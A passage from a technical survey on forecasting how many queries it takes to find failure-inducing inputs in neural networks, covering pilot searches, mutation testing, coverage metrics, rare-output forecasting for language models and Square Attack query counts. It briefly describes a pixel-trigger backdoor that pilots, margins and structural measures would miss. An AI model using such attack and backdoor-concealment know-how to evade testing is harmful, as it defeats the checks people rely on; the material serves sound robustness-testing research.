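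A tester can also check for bad scores before relying on a distance. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes such checks for gradient-based attacks. One is meant to detect noisy scores. It compares the loss (the attack's objective) at an input with the loss at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001, and raises a warning if the average relative change is 10% or more. This takes about 100 queries and no gradients. On a plateau the change would be close to zero, so a very low value could also be a warning. For attacks stuck in flat regions, Pintor and colleagues propose rerunning the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Failures are then certain to exist, so if the attack still finds none, the cause is the shape of the scores or the attack itself, not the distance to the boundary. Pintor and colleagues use these checks to diagnose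 failed attacks, not to forecast how many queries a gradient-free search will need.

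## The view that only trial searches forecast effort

On the most sceptical view, the only reliable way to forecast effort is to search for a while, count the failures found and extrapolate. Such a pilot search is the full search stopped early, so it runs into flat scores and badly sized steps, which a critical radius doesn't reflect.

### Planting faults and counting the ones that tests reveal

Guglielmo and colleagues took this position on ordinary software in 2021, when they abandoned correlations between code measures and testing outcomes. They objected that outcomes such as test suite size partly reflect testers' arbitrary decisions. They also noted that models trained on past projects are rarely as precise on new ones. Instead, they planted faults in a program and checked which ones an automatic test generator revealed.

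Each planted fault is a mutant, a copy of the program with one small change, such as a different number. The tests come from EvoSuite, an evolutionary test generator for Java, which serves as a reference tester of the same ability for every class. Some mutants may be out of its reach for reasons unrelated to the program's design. To identify them, the researchers also run EvoSuite on a version of the program with extra methods, called setters, that write any value directly into the program's variables. A mutant counts only if some test, with or without the setters, makes its internal state differ from the original's. The two measures are shares of these mutants:

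- Controllability is the share whose state a test can change without the added setters.
- Observability is the share that a test reveals through a visible difference in the result.

Guglielmo, Mariani and Denaro give an example of poor controllability in *Measuring Software Testability via Automatically Generated Test Cases*. A method returns −1 when the variable "state" is negative, and the mutant returns 1. To make the variable negative through the class's ordinary methods, a test has to set the mode to exactly 10, the scale above 10,000 and the sensor below zero, and then call an update. EvoSuite consistently failed to find this combination. With a setter, it can set the variable to −3 and reach the mutant immediately.

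The 2021 study applied the two measures to Closure Compiler, a Java program of 483 classes that processes JavaScript. Guglielmo and colleagues generated 51,707 mutants, and the tests changed the internal state of 29,441 of them. Of these 29,441, the tests changed 28,847 without setters, for an overall controllability of 0.98, and revealed 21,920, for an overall observability of 0.74. Most of the faults that the tests could reach were therefore easy to reach, but the tests could not detect about a quarter of the faults they reached.

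Neither measure includes the other 22,266 mutants, 43% of the total. Some were probably beyond EvoSuite's abilities, but others may have been very hard to reach, and dropping those has the same effect as dropping censored runs.

The researchers had no independent measure of testability to compare with their scores, so they inspected the ten lowest-scoring and five highest-scoring classes on each measure. Most low scores had a plausible explanation, such as methods that a test must call in a particular order. But for four of the 20 low scores, they found nothing wrong with the class and attributed the score to EvoSuite's randomness. The inspection is weak confirmation because they already knew the scores they were trying to explain.

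The researchers also saw no clear relation between class size and testability. The low-scoring and high-scoring classes for observability overlapped in size, but for controllability, nine of the ten low-scoring classes had fewer than 200 lines and all five high-scoring classes had more than 300. However, the researchers had picked the top-scoring classes with the most mutants, which favours large classes, so this sample can't show whether size and testability are related.

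The later study covers 598 methods (the units of code that make up a class) from three Java projects. Guglielmo and colleagues multiplied each method's controllability by its observability to get a testability score. They compared this score with the number of distinct methods called by the tests that programmers had written for the method. The table shows rank correlations with that number. A useful score should correlate negatively with it, because methods that are easy to test should need simpler tests.

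| Project | Methods with a conclusive score | Testability score | Best code measure | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFreeChart | 206 of 246 | −0.51 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Closure Compiler | 68 of 111 | −0.41 | 0.30 | Not significant |
| OpenMRS | 141 of 241 | −0.45 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The testability score did about as well as the best code measure on JFreeChart, better on Closure Compiler and somewhat worse on OpenMRS. It was only weakly related to lines of code (−0.16 to −0.28), so it wasn't just measuring size. The researchers also averaged its ranking with that of a code measure, the number of classes a method depends on through its calls. The correlation with test complexity then rose from 0.50 to 0.58 on JFreeChart, from 0.23 to 0.30 on Closure Compiler and from 0.51 to 0.53 on OpenMRS. They conclude that testers should combine the two kinds of measure, a milder position than they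 took in 2021.

The results modestly support the sceptical view. The outcome is still a property of tests that people chose to write. The 2021 study criticised outcomes of this kind, though the researchers argue that this one depends less on arbitrary choices than the number of tests does. Also, between 16% and 41% of the methods had no conclusive score, often because they needed inputs, such as files, that EvoSuite can't produce.

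### From a pilot search to a forecast

Testers know where a planted fault is, but they don't know where a neural network's failures are or whether it has any. If the search draws inputs independently at random, a pilot search can still estimate p, the share of inputs that fail. If n tries find k failures, the estimate of p is k/n, and the forecast mean effort is n/k tries per failure.

If 2,000 queries produce four failures, the forecast is 500 queries per failure, but the 95% interval runs from about 195 to 1,835. The relative error shrinks only as 1/√k, where k is the number of failures found. A forecast accurate to within about 20% therefore takes around 100 failures, and so about 100 times as many queries as an average search for one.

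A pilot of this kind can't save effort on the search it forecasts, because the first failure it counts also ends that search. It helps a tester who has many similar searches to run, perhaps one for each of 10,000 seeds, or who wants to compare several networks.

If the pilot finds no failures in n tries, the estimate of p is zero, but the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. The chance that n tries all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, any p above 3/n would produce a pilot with no failures less than about 5% of the time.

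For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.001, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the mean effort is at least 1,000 queries. This is fewer than the 3,000 queries made because the misses could be bad luck. If p were exactly 0.001, the chance of 3,000 misses would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0497. The bound gives no upper limit on the effort, because p could be one in a billion or zero. To show that the mean effort is at least a million queries, the tester would need three million tries without a failure.

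A tester who wants to know how much longer to search has to assume something about p beforehand. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the pilot, the chance that the next m tries also find nothing is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 tries that find no failure, the next 3,000 have about an even chance of finding one, and the next 27,000 have about a 90% chance. The mean number of further tries is infinite under this assumption, because very small values of p remain possible and would require enormous numbers of tries. The forecast is also too optimistic for a tester who had reason to think that failures were rare or absent.

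Differences between seeds can make a pilot's forecast wrong even when the pilot finds plenty of failures. In the split network described earlier, half the seeds have a 0.01 chance of failure per try and half have a 0.00001 chance. If the tester picks a new random seed for every try in the pilot, the average chance is about 0.005, so 3,000 tries find about 15 failures and the forecast is about 200 queries. But a search that stays with one seed takes 50,050 queries on average. The forecast is too low because it is the reciprocal of the average chance, while the mean effort is the average of the reciprocals. A tester who makes enough tries from each seed and records which seeds produced the failures can at least see that the seeds differ.

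### Searches that learn as they go

All these formulas assume that p is constant, but it changes in a search that learns from its results. Suppose a guided search has to make ten improvements before the network fails, and each query has a 1/2 chance of producing the next one. The mean effort is 20 queries, but no run can find a failure in its first nine queries. If a tester makes 600 pilot runs of five queries each, all 3,000 queries miss. The 3/n rule would give a mean effort of at least 1,000 queries, 50 times the true value.

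Extrapolating from a pilot can also overestimate the success rate. Suppose 80% of runs find a failure within 200 queries, while the rest get stuck at a local optimum and never find one. A pilot of complete runs with a limit of 200 queries would show an 80% success rate. A tester who assumed that every further 200 queries had the same chance of success would expect 99.2% of searches to succeed within 600 queries, but the true figure would stay at 80%.

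The usual statistics still apply if the tester counts complete, independent runs instead of queries. If 30 runs of up to 10,000 queries each find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate at that limit is about 3/30, or 10%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator can describe how the success rate grows with the number of queries up to that limit. Neither method can forecast the success rate at 100,000 queries without an assumption about how the search behaves beyond the first 10,000.

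Before a trial search finds its first failure, its scores give some indication of how many queries it will need. If the margin has fallen steadily from 0.9 to 0.6 in the first 100 queries, a straight line reaches zero at query 300. This forecast uses much more information than a count of failures, which is still zero, but it would be wrong if the margin leveled off at 0.2, and the first 100 queries might give no sign of that.

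### What TEASMA and GIST predict

Two methods from 2023 make forecasts from tests of neural networks, but neither predicts search effort. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) predicts how many of an image classifier's known faults a given test set would detect, so a tester can decide whether the set is good enough before paying people to label it.

They use a clustering algorithm to group the training images that the network misclassifies by similar features, and treat each cluster as one fault. A test set's fault detection rate is the share of clusters with at least one image in the set. To predict this rate, they create mutants of the trained network by altering its weights, units or layers, and compute a mutation score. An image counts towards the score if the original network classifies it correctly and the mutant doesn't.

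For example, suppose a test set of handwritten digits contains two 3s, a 5 and a 7, and the original network gets all four right. One mutant misclassifies the 5 and one of the 3s, which come from two classes. The other misclassifies all four digits, which come from three classes. With two mutants and ten possible digits, the score is (2 + 3)/(2 × 10) = 0.25.

The method then takes many samples of different sizes from the training set, calculates the mutation score and fault detection rate of each, and fits a curve that predicts the rate from the score. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested these curves on samples from separate test sets, for eight combinations of network and image collection. The predicted and actual rates had an R² of at least 0.94 in every case, and the root mean square error averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

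These forecasts are accurate, but they predict the fault detection rate of a fixed set of ordinary images, not the effort a search needs to change an image until the network fails. The evaluation also excluded fault clusters that contained no misclassified test images, so it doesn't show how well the method handles faults that the available images never trigger.

A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of 0.2 on one network and 0.8 on another. A curve fitted to the first network would have been badly wrong on the second, so Abbasishahkoo and colleagues fit a new curve for every network. If effort forecasts behave similarly, testers would need trial results from the network they are testing, as the sceptical view holds.

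The other method is meant to avoid repeating a search for every new network. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, reuse failure-inducing inputs that earlier searches found on other networks trained for the same task. Their method has two phases:

1. Take each network that already has a test set and treat it as if it were new. Check whether the tests from similar networks expose more of the same types of fault as its own tests. If they do, the measure of similarity is usable.
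2. For a network that really is new, calculate its similarity to the others and run the test sets from the most similar ones.

The similarity measures compare either the networks' internal activations or their outputs, so all of them require running the trained networks. No measure worked best in every case, and the results varied even between networks of the same architecture trained from different random starting weights.

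A single well-chosen test set recovered roughly 20% to 45% of the fault types that a new search would have exposed. Four sets together recovered more, but choosing them by similarity was then little better than choosing them at random. For tests generated by fuzzing, the four sets ranked highest by similarity recovered a median of 71% to 83% of the fault types, depending on the architecture, while four random sets recovered 69% to 79%. Random choice did slightly better on one of the five architectures.

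GIST predicts which existing tests are worth running, not how long a new search will take. Tambon and colleagues report that generating 1,000 inputs by fuzzing took about 2,300 seconds on a 20-layer network and 8,000 on a 110-layer one. These times depend on both the number of queries and the time per query. Preparing GIST took about 9,800 seconds in the fuzzing experiments, longer than a single search, so the method saves time only if several networks share that preparation.

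Stored tests could also serve as a quick pilot. If 50 of 1,000 old failure-inducing inputs also fail on the new network, a tester who tries them in random order needs about 20 queries to find the first failure. A search from scratch might need thousands, so the effort depends on the tests the tester already has as well as on the network.

### Failures too rare to appear in a pilot

A tester can learn more from a language model than a count of failures, because the model usually samples its words from probabilities it computes. The same prompt can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Each prompt therefore has some probability of producing the failure, and a tester can sometimes calculate that probability even when it is far too small for the failure to show up in samples.

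Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest of these chances in a small evaluation to forecast the highest in a much larger one. The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises, once the threshold is high enough. The method works as follows:

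1. Take a sample of prompts and find each one's probability q of producing the failure. For a specific piece of text, the model's own word probabilities give q directly.
2. Convert each q to a score, s = −ln(−ln q), which spreads out the values near the top.
3. Rank the prompts by score. The share of prompts that score at least as high as the one in place i is i/n.
4. Plot the logarithm of this share against s for the highest-scoring prompts and fit a straight line.
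5. Extend the line to a share of 1/m, where m is the number of prompts in the larger set, and convert the score back to a probability.

In a hypothetical pilot of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest q is e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, and the highest is e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. Sampling one answer per prompt would almost certainly find no failures. But −ln q halves from 20 to 10 between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%, and on the fitted line it halves again with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

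| Number of prompts | −ln q for the highest prompt | Highest q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the pilot) | 10 | 0.000045 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

The forecast probability that at least one of 100,000 prompts will produce the failure is about 1 in 12. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several undesirable behaviours at up to a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation used.

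The line depends on a few extreme prompts, so small changes in the pilot noticeably change the forecast. If the highest prompt in the example had −ln q = 11 instead of 10, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 0.082 to 0.036.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the related problem of estimating how often a small language model produces a particular output over a distribution of inputs. One of its methods is importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to cause the output and then corrects for the bias. Suppose a tester makes the relevant inputs 1,000 times as common as usual, and 5 of 1,000 draws produce the output. Each of the 5 counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimated probability is 0.005/1,000, or five in a million. Random sampling would need about 200,000 draws to find one case.

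One approach is importance sampling. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates it to the rare output. Both were more accurate than plain random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. If the estimated probability of the output is p, a random search takes 1/p tries on average, but the estimate doesn't directly give the mean effort of a guided search. Importance sampling also includes a search of its own, because it has to find inputs that cause the output, and the versions tested use gradients to do this.

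An image classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so each input's chance of failure is either 0 or 1. A tester could extrapolate the margin instead. Suppose that among 1,000 random changes to a seed, the lowest 1% of margins are below 0.5 and the lowest 0.1% are below 0.4. If every tenfold drop in the share of changes lowers the margin by another 0.1, the margin reaches zero for one change in ten million. But if the margins follow a normal distribution that matches the same two values, it reaches zero for about one change in 2.5 billion. Both curves fit the measured values, but their effort forecasts differ by a factor of 250.

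### Before training and beyond the sample

A pilot search needs a trained network, so it comes too late for some decisions. A team choosing between a 20-layer and a 110-layer design can calculate both parameter counts before training either one, but it would have to train a network before a pilot could show that the network is easy to break.

Defenders of trial searches can reply that a parameter count forecasts effort only after someone has searched trained networks to measure how effort varies with it. A team could run trial searches on its earlier networks, or on small versions of both designs, and use the results to predict the effort for its next network. A forecast based on structure would then be a summary of past trial searches. This sensibly combines the two views, but it works only if the relationship between structure and effort carries over to new networks, and the relationship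 between mutation score and fault detection did not carry over.

Pilots can also miss rare failures altogether, because extrapolation depends on near misses and some failures don't have any. Suppose a backdoor makes a network misbehave only when nine particular pixels each have one exact value out of 256. There are about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, so random changes to those pixels would almost never find the right one. If the other combinations leave the scores unchanged, neither the margins nor a fitted tail would reveal the backdoor.

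The 3/n bound still holds here, but only for inputs drawn the same way as the pilot's. Someone who knows the trigger needs only one query. Sampled estimates of the critical radius can also miss such a trigger, and structural measures don't change when someone plants a backdoor by altering the weights. A complete verifier could find the trigger if it were among the inputs being checked and the computation finished.

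## Whether measures from software testing carry over to networks

A neural network runs as a computer program, so a tester could try to apply software measures of complexity and coverage to it. No published study seems to have compared a network's cyclomatic complexity with search effort, but a few small calculations show why it would be a poor predictor. Researchers have studied coverage much more closely.

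### Cyclomatic complexity of a network

A very short program can compute a feedforward network, because values only pass from each layer to the next. For the hidden layers, the program loops over the layers, the units in each layer and the inputs to each unit. After computing a unit's weighted sum, it checks whether the sum is negative. That check is one decision, and each of the three loops adds another, whether to continue or stop. These four decisions give the program a cyclomatic complexity of 5.

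The program's complexity is 5 whether the network has 13 parameters or 100 million, because the layer sizes and weights are data that the program reads. Training changes only the weights, so it doesn't affect the complexity. But a programmer could lower the complexity without changing the network by replacing the inner loops with a call to a library.

The programmer could also write the program out in full, with a separate comparison for every ReLU unit. Its cyclomatic complexity is then the number of units plus one, regardless of how they are arranged. For example, suppose two networks each have 784 inputs and 10 outputs, but one has two hidden layers of 100 units and the other has a single hidden layer of 200. Both have a complexity of 201, although the first has 89,610 parameters and the second has 159,010.

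The 13-parameter network from the earlier sections has three ReLU units, so its complexity is 4 for any value of its output weight c. However, c determines how many queries random search needs.

The code measures that worked better on ordinary programs don't help with networks either. Nesting depth predicted coverage fairly well in Ferrer and colleagues' artificial programs. But a network computes every unit's sum whatever the other units do, so no comparison is nested inside another, and the nesting depth is 1 for every network.

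Ferrer and colleagues' own measure, branch coverage expectation, assumed a probability for each branch. On the 13-parameter network, even the exact probabilities would not help. If x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are always on and h₃ is on half the time for every value of c, because c multiplies the output of h₃ and doesn't affect when h₃ switches on.

### What neuron coverage counts

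Ordinary code coverage is also of little use for testing networks, since a single input usually executes every line of the program. DeepXplore, a testing tool introduced in 2017, measures coverage by counting activated units instead of executed lines. It alters images to make similarly trained networks disagree about them and to activate as many units as possible.

If N is the set of units, T the set of tests and t a threshold, then

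neuron coverage = (number of units in N whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) / |N|.

Here are three tests of the 13-parameter network with c = 3, where an output below zero is a failure.

| Test | Input (x, y) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

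With a threshold of 0, test A alone covers two of the three units, or 67%. Adding either B or C brings coverage to 100%, but only C reveals a failure. With a threshold of 0.5, A and B together cover two units, and A and C cover all three. These coverage figures would be the same for c = 2, when the network has no failures.

DeepGauge, a set of finer measures, followed in 2018. One of them, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of each unit's output on the training data into k equal sections and counts the share of all k × |N| sections that the tests reach. Suppose each unit in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and k = 4, so there are 12 sections. Tests A and B together reach six of them, and so do A and C. Both pairs therefore have 50% coverage, although only one contains a failure.

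Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. Each unit has one region below its range and one above, so three units have six regions. If h₃ had never exceeded 0.5 on the training data, test C would cover one of the six. A related measure, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper regions, so test C would cover one of three.

Plain neuron coverage can be very easy to satisfy. According to one early report, 25 random MNIST images bring it close to 100%. Raising the threshold makes it harder to satisfy, but coverage then depends heavily on the value chosen. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) rescaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage of ordinary images. On a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, coverage was 95% at a threshold of 0, 27% at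 0.2 and 1.3% at 0.75.

None of these measures is structural, because calculating them requires a trained network, a set of tests and access to the units' outputs. A tester who sees only scores or labels doesn't have that access.

### Coverage and failures in the same network

Early support for coverage came from experiments in which adding adversarial examples to a test set raised coverage. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that adding any images can raise coverage. On a ResNet-20, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 58.5% k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 images altered by an attack raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.5%.

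They then kept the size of the test set fixed at 1,000 images. For each of nine networks, they made 500 sets by mixing ordinary and altered images in random proportions, and calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of altered images. They repeated this with different attacks, for 29 combinations of network and attack. The correlation for k-multisection coverage was at least 0.4 in only one combination and significantly negative in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the measures based on units, but its correlation reached 0.4 in only five combinations. Some altered images don't fool the network, so Chen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that the network got wrong, and reached the same overall conclusion.

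Surprise coverage, a different kind of measure, did better. It scores each test by how unusual its activations are compared with those from the training data, then measures how much of the range of scores the tests reach. One version, which uses an estimate of how likely the activations are, had correlations of about 0.91 on LeNet-5 with MNIST, but its correlations on ResNet-50 with ImageNet were all within 0.04 of zero. The results also depended on the upper limit chosen for the range. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlations on LeNet-5 fell to between −0.23 and 0.08.

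Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether raising coverage helps a search find failures. They took two gradient-based attacks, Carlini–Wagner (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD), and added a term to the objective that rewards even activity across a layer's units, so that more units pass the threshold. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images for eight networks and compared coverage with the share of images the network got wrong.

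With eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, there were 64 possible correlations between coverage and failures. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive ones came from the CW attack on an MNIST network with ten hidden layers. At a threshold of 0.2, the correlation on this network was 0.76 under CW but −0.16 under the PGD attack. On a similar network with five hidden layers, it was negative under both attacks. A tester therefore couldn't tell from a network's design, or even from results with a different attack, whether higher coverage would go with more failures.

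Giving more weight to coverage also lowered the attacks' average success rate, from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the greatest weight. This is direct evidence against using coverage in a search objective, though it applies only to this way of raising coverage and only to searches that use gradients. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

These correlations compare test sets on one network at a time. A perfect correlation would help a tester choose between test sets, but it still wouldn't show which of two networks has failures that take longer to find.

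### Coverage and robustness across a hundred networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) made the comparison between networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Their study is separate from the survey of evolutionary search by Dong, Wang and colleagues.

They trained 25 networks from four families (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet), 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three gradient-based methods and retrained it separately with the adversarial examples from each method, producing 75 more networks. They then calculated 25 metrics, including several kinds of coverage, using the same original images for all networks trained on a given dataset. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates the critical radius, and a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

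They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that two measures put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. Neuron coverage had a τ between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. If there are no ties, a τ of −0.29 means that about 35% of pairs are in the same order and 65% in opposite orders. Networks with higher coverage were therefore slightly less robust by the CLEVER estimate, the opposite of what supporters of coverage would expect. The only positive correlation was a weak one on CIFAR-10, between strong neuron activation coverage and the CLEVER score.

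If retraining a network on tests that raise coverage makes it more robust, changes in coverage and robustness should be related. Dong and colleagues found no such relation, with one exception. On CIFAR-10, increases in one variant of coverage, which counts the most active units in each layer, went with decreases in CLEVER robustness scores.

This study is the most relevant of the coverage studies for ranking networks, because it covers many architectures and both ordinary and adversarial training. However, it didn't measure how many queries a gradient-free search needs. Its 100 networks also come from only 25 original ones, so they aren't 100 independent cases. Some correlations between other metrics differed between families, and GoogLeNet networks often showed the opposite pattern to LeNet and VGG. A forecast fitted to one family might therefore be wrong for another.

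Coverage also saves little computation. Dong and colleagues found that the coverage measures took longer to calculate than any other group of metrics. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, k-multisection coverage took an average of 8.4 minutes for 1,000 images, and 41 minutes on ResNet-50. If the images have labels, the runs used to calculate coverage also show which images the network gets wrong, so they serve as a small pilot search.

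### The case for keeping coverage

Defenders of coverage can object that nobody designed it to rank networks. Code coverage shows which parts of a program the tests have missed, and a program with high coverage may still have many faults. On this view, Dong and colleagues tested a claim that a careful user of coverage wouldn't make. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and warn against using coverage as the objective when generating tests, but they don't dismiss coverage altogether.

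Coverage may also indicate how varied a test set is. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 empirical studies. One of these, by Yan and others in 2024, compared test sets of equal size and found that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes in the set, particularly when there were few classes. Surprise coverage rose with the number of failures instead. Neuron coverage might therefore be useful to a tester who wants varied tests, even if it doesn't lead to more failures.

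The better results for surprise coverage suggest that researchers may have abandoned coverage after testing only its crudest forms, but newer evidence is mixed. A 2025 study by Zhou and others found that some coverage measures correlated with violations of expected behaviour, but not consistently across datasets, test set sizes and kinds of altered input. Guo and colleagues, who include this study in their survey, conclude that structural coverage is only weakly linked to robustness and that higher coverage doesn't necessarily help detect more errors. They recommend measures that relate more directly to what the tester wants to find.

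Poor software may also have limited the use of coverage. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which practitioners described the existing metrics and tools as difficult to use. ADEPT runs neuron coverage, surprise measures and mutation scores through a single interface, which should make them easier to compare. It calculates these measures but offers no new evidence that any of them predicts failures.

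A bigger problem for forecasting is that few studies recorded search effort. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies of coverage-guided test generation that report the number or share of tests generated, often counting only those that reveal errors. Only 11 report the average time or number of iterations needed to generate tests. Most of the field's evidence also comes from image classifiers, most commonly LeNet, VGG and ResNet, so we can infer little from it about language models.

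### Coverage as the objective of a gradient-free search

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, tested coverage as a guide for a search without gradients. They searched for combinations of image corruptions that greatly reduce a network's accuracy while leaving the images close to the originals. They used one image classifier, CaiT-S36, and four corruptions: speckle noise, blur, brightness and pixelation. Each corruption had six levels, including none, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

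The researchers ran the network on 10,000 images for every combination, so they knew which combinations were best. These were the 27 on the Pareto front, meaning that for each of them, no other combination did at least as well on both accuracy loss and image similarity and better on one. The experiment compared TESTNAV, an evolutionary search that uses accuracy loss and image similarity as its objectives, with searches that each used only one of seven other metrics. Four were kinds of neuron coverage, two measured surprise, and one measured the network's uncertainty.

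The results for coverage depended on how Arif and colleagues measured image similarity. When the measure compared each image with its original, TESTNAV found 99.3% of the front on average, k-multisection coverage found 90.0%, and coverage of the most active units found 49.6%. When the measure compared the whole collection of corrupted images with the originals, k-multisection coverage matched TESTNAV at 99.3%.

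This result is better for coverage than the earlier studies would suggest, but the experiment's design makes it hard to interpret as a measure of search effort. Each search could make 6,480 proposals, five times the number of possible combinations, though proposals could repeat. A search could therefore find nearly the whole front by trying nearly every combination. Arif and colleagues also measured the share of good combinations found, whereas a tester looking for a first failure would stop much earlier. The experiment used only one classifier, so it can't show whether coverage ranks networks by how hard their failures are to find.

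### Coverage and depth

Depth could still forecast search effort indirectly if it had a regular effect on coverage and coverage had a regular effect on failures. The studies above give little support to the link between coverage and failures. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) investigated the link between depth and coverage by measuring the coverage of ordinary test images on ten networks with 5 to 54 layers.

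| Network | Layers | Dataset | Coverage at threshold 0.3 | At 0.75 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 5 | MNIST | 55% | 24% | 24% |
| LeNet-4 | 6 | MNIST | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| LeNet-5 | 7 | MNIST | 83% | 67% | 64% |
| VGG11 | 11 | CIFAR-10 | 88% | 48% | 21% |
| VGG13 | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 87% | 47% | 21% |
| VGG16 | 16 | CIFAR-10 | 89% | 46% | 20% |
| VGG19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 88% | 42% | 17% |
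| ResNet18 | 21 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| ResNet34 | 37 | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 72% | 37% |
| ResNet50 | 54 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 59% | 20% |

Li and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage falls as depth increases. Their figures support this for VGG and ResNet at high thresholds, but in the LeNet networks coverage rises with depth at every threshold. Across all ten networks, the strength and direction of the relation depend on the threshold. The rank correlation between depth and coverage is 0.96 at a threshold of 0.3, which would make depth a nearly perfect predictor of coverage, but it is 0.36 at 0.75 and −0.39 at 0.9.

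Even the correlation of 0.96 doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because architecture and dataset change along with it. The three shallowest networks are all LeNets trained on MNIST, and the three deepest are all ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Within the VGG family, where architecture and dataset stay the same, coverage at a threshold of 0.3 hardly changes between 11 and 19 layers. The study also didn't search for failures, so it can't show whether they were harder to find in the networks with lower coverage.

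Depth may have a clearer effect on units that rarely switch between on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, report that switching certain units takes exponentially more queries as trained ReLU networks get deeper. A search that tried to see every unit in both states could therefore take much longer on a deep network. Nesting has a similar effect in ordinary programs, where a search may take a very long time to reach the innermost block.

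However, reaching a unit's rare state and finding a failure can take very different numbers of queries. Suppose the 13-parameter network has a fourth unit, h₄ = max(0, x + y − 1.99). If x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1, this unit is on for one input in 20,000. With c = 3 and an output weight of 1 on h₄, one input in eight still fails. Random search therefore needs 8 queries on average to find a failure and 20,000 to switch on the fourth unit.

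If we instead set c = 2 and the output weight on h₄ to −200, the network fails only when h₄ is on. The design is the same and h₄ is on just as rarely, but finding a failure now takes at least 20,000 queries on average. If depth makes units like h₄ turn on less often, it will predict search effort only for networks whose failures depend on such units. No published study seems to have measured how often failures in trained networks depend on them.

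## Whether size and architecture matter once training is held fixed

The most direct way to test whether a network's structure predicts search effort is to run the same searches on several networks and compare the effort with each network's depth and parameter count. Few studies report enough figures for this, and those that do mostly compare networks that also differ in training, accuracy or data, so any effect of size has to be separated from these differences.

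### Three ImageNet networks under the same searches

The first table shows how many queries Square Attack, a random search that changes squares of pixels, needed on the three classifiers that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. The query counts include only successful searches. The layer and parameter counts come from the networks' standard designs.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Standard image size | Mean, l∞ | Median, l∞ | Mean, l2 | Median, l2 |
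|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138 million | 224 by 224 | 31 | 1 | 377 | 109 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 26 million | 224 by 224 | 73 | 11 | 616 | 170 |
| Inception v3 | 48 | 24 million | 299 by 299 | 197 | 24 | 1,100 | 385 |

The networks rank in the same order in all four query columns, with VGG-16 the easiest to break and Inception v3 the hardest. Among these networks, those with more parameters are easier to break. VGG-16 is also the shallowest, but ranking by depth swaps the other two, so depth has a rank correlation of 0.5 with difficulty.

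Parameter count is also an imprecise measure of size. One layer of VGG-16, which connects 25,088 values to 4,096 units, has 103 million weights, about three-quarters of the network's total. Inception v3 has an extra output used only during training. Counting that output's parameters brings the total to about 27 million, slightly more than ResNet-50's, and changes the rank correlation between parameter count and effort from −1 to −0.5.

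Three networks are too few to establish whether a measure predicts search effort, because an unrelated measure would rank them in exactly the order of effort, or exactly the reverse, one time in three by chance.

The ranking itself is more reliable, because other searches produce it too. The next table gives the number of queries per success, assuming every failed search used all 10,000 of its queries. The two DFO searches are evolution strategies.

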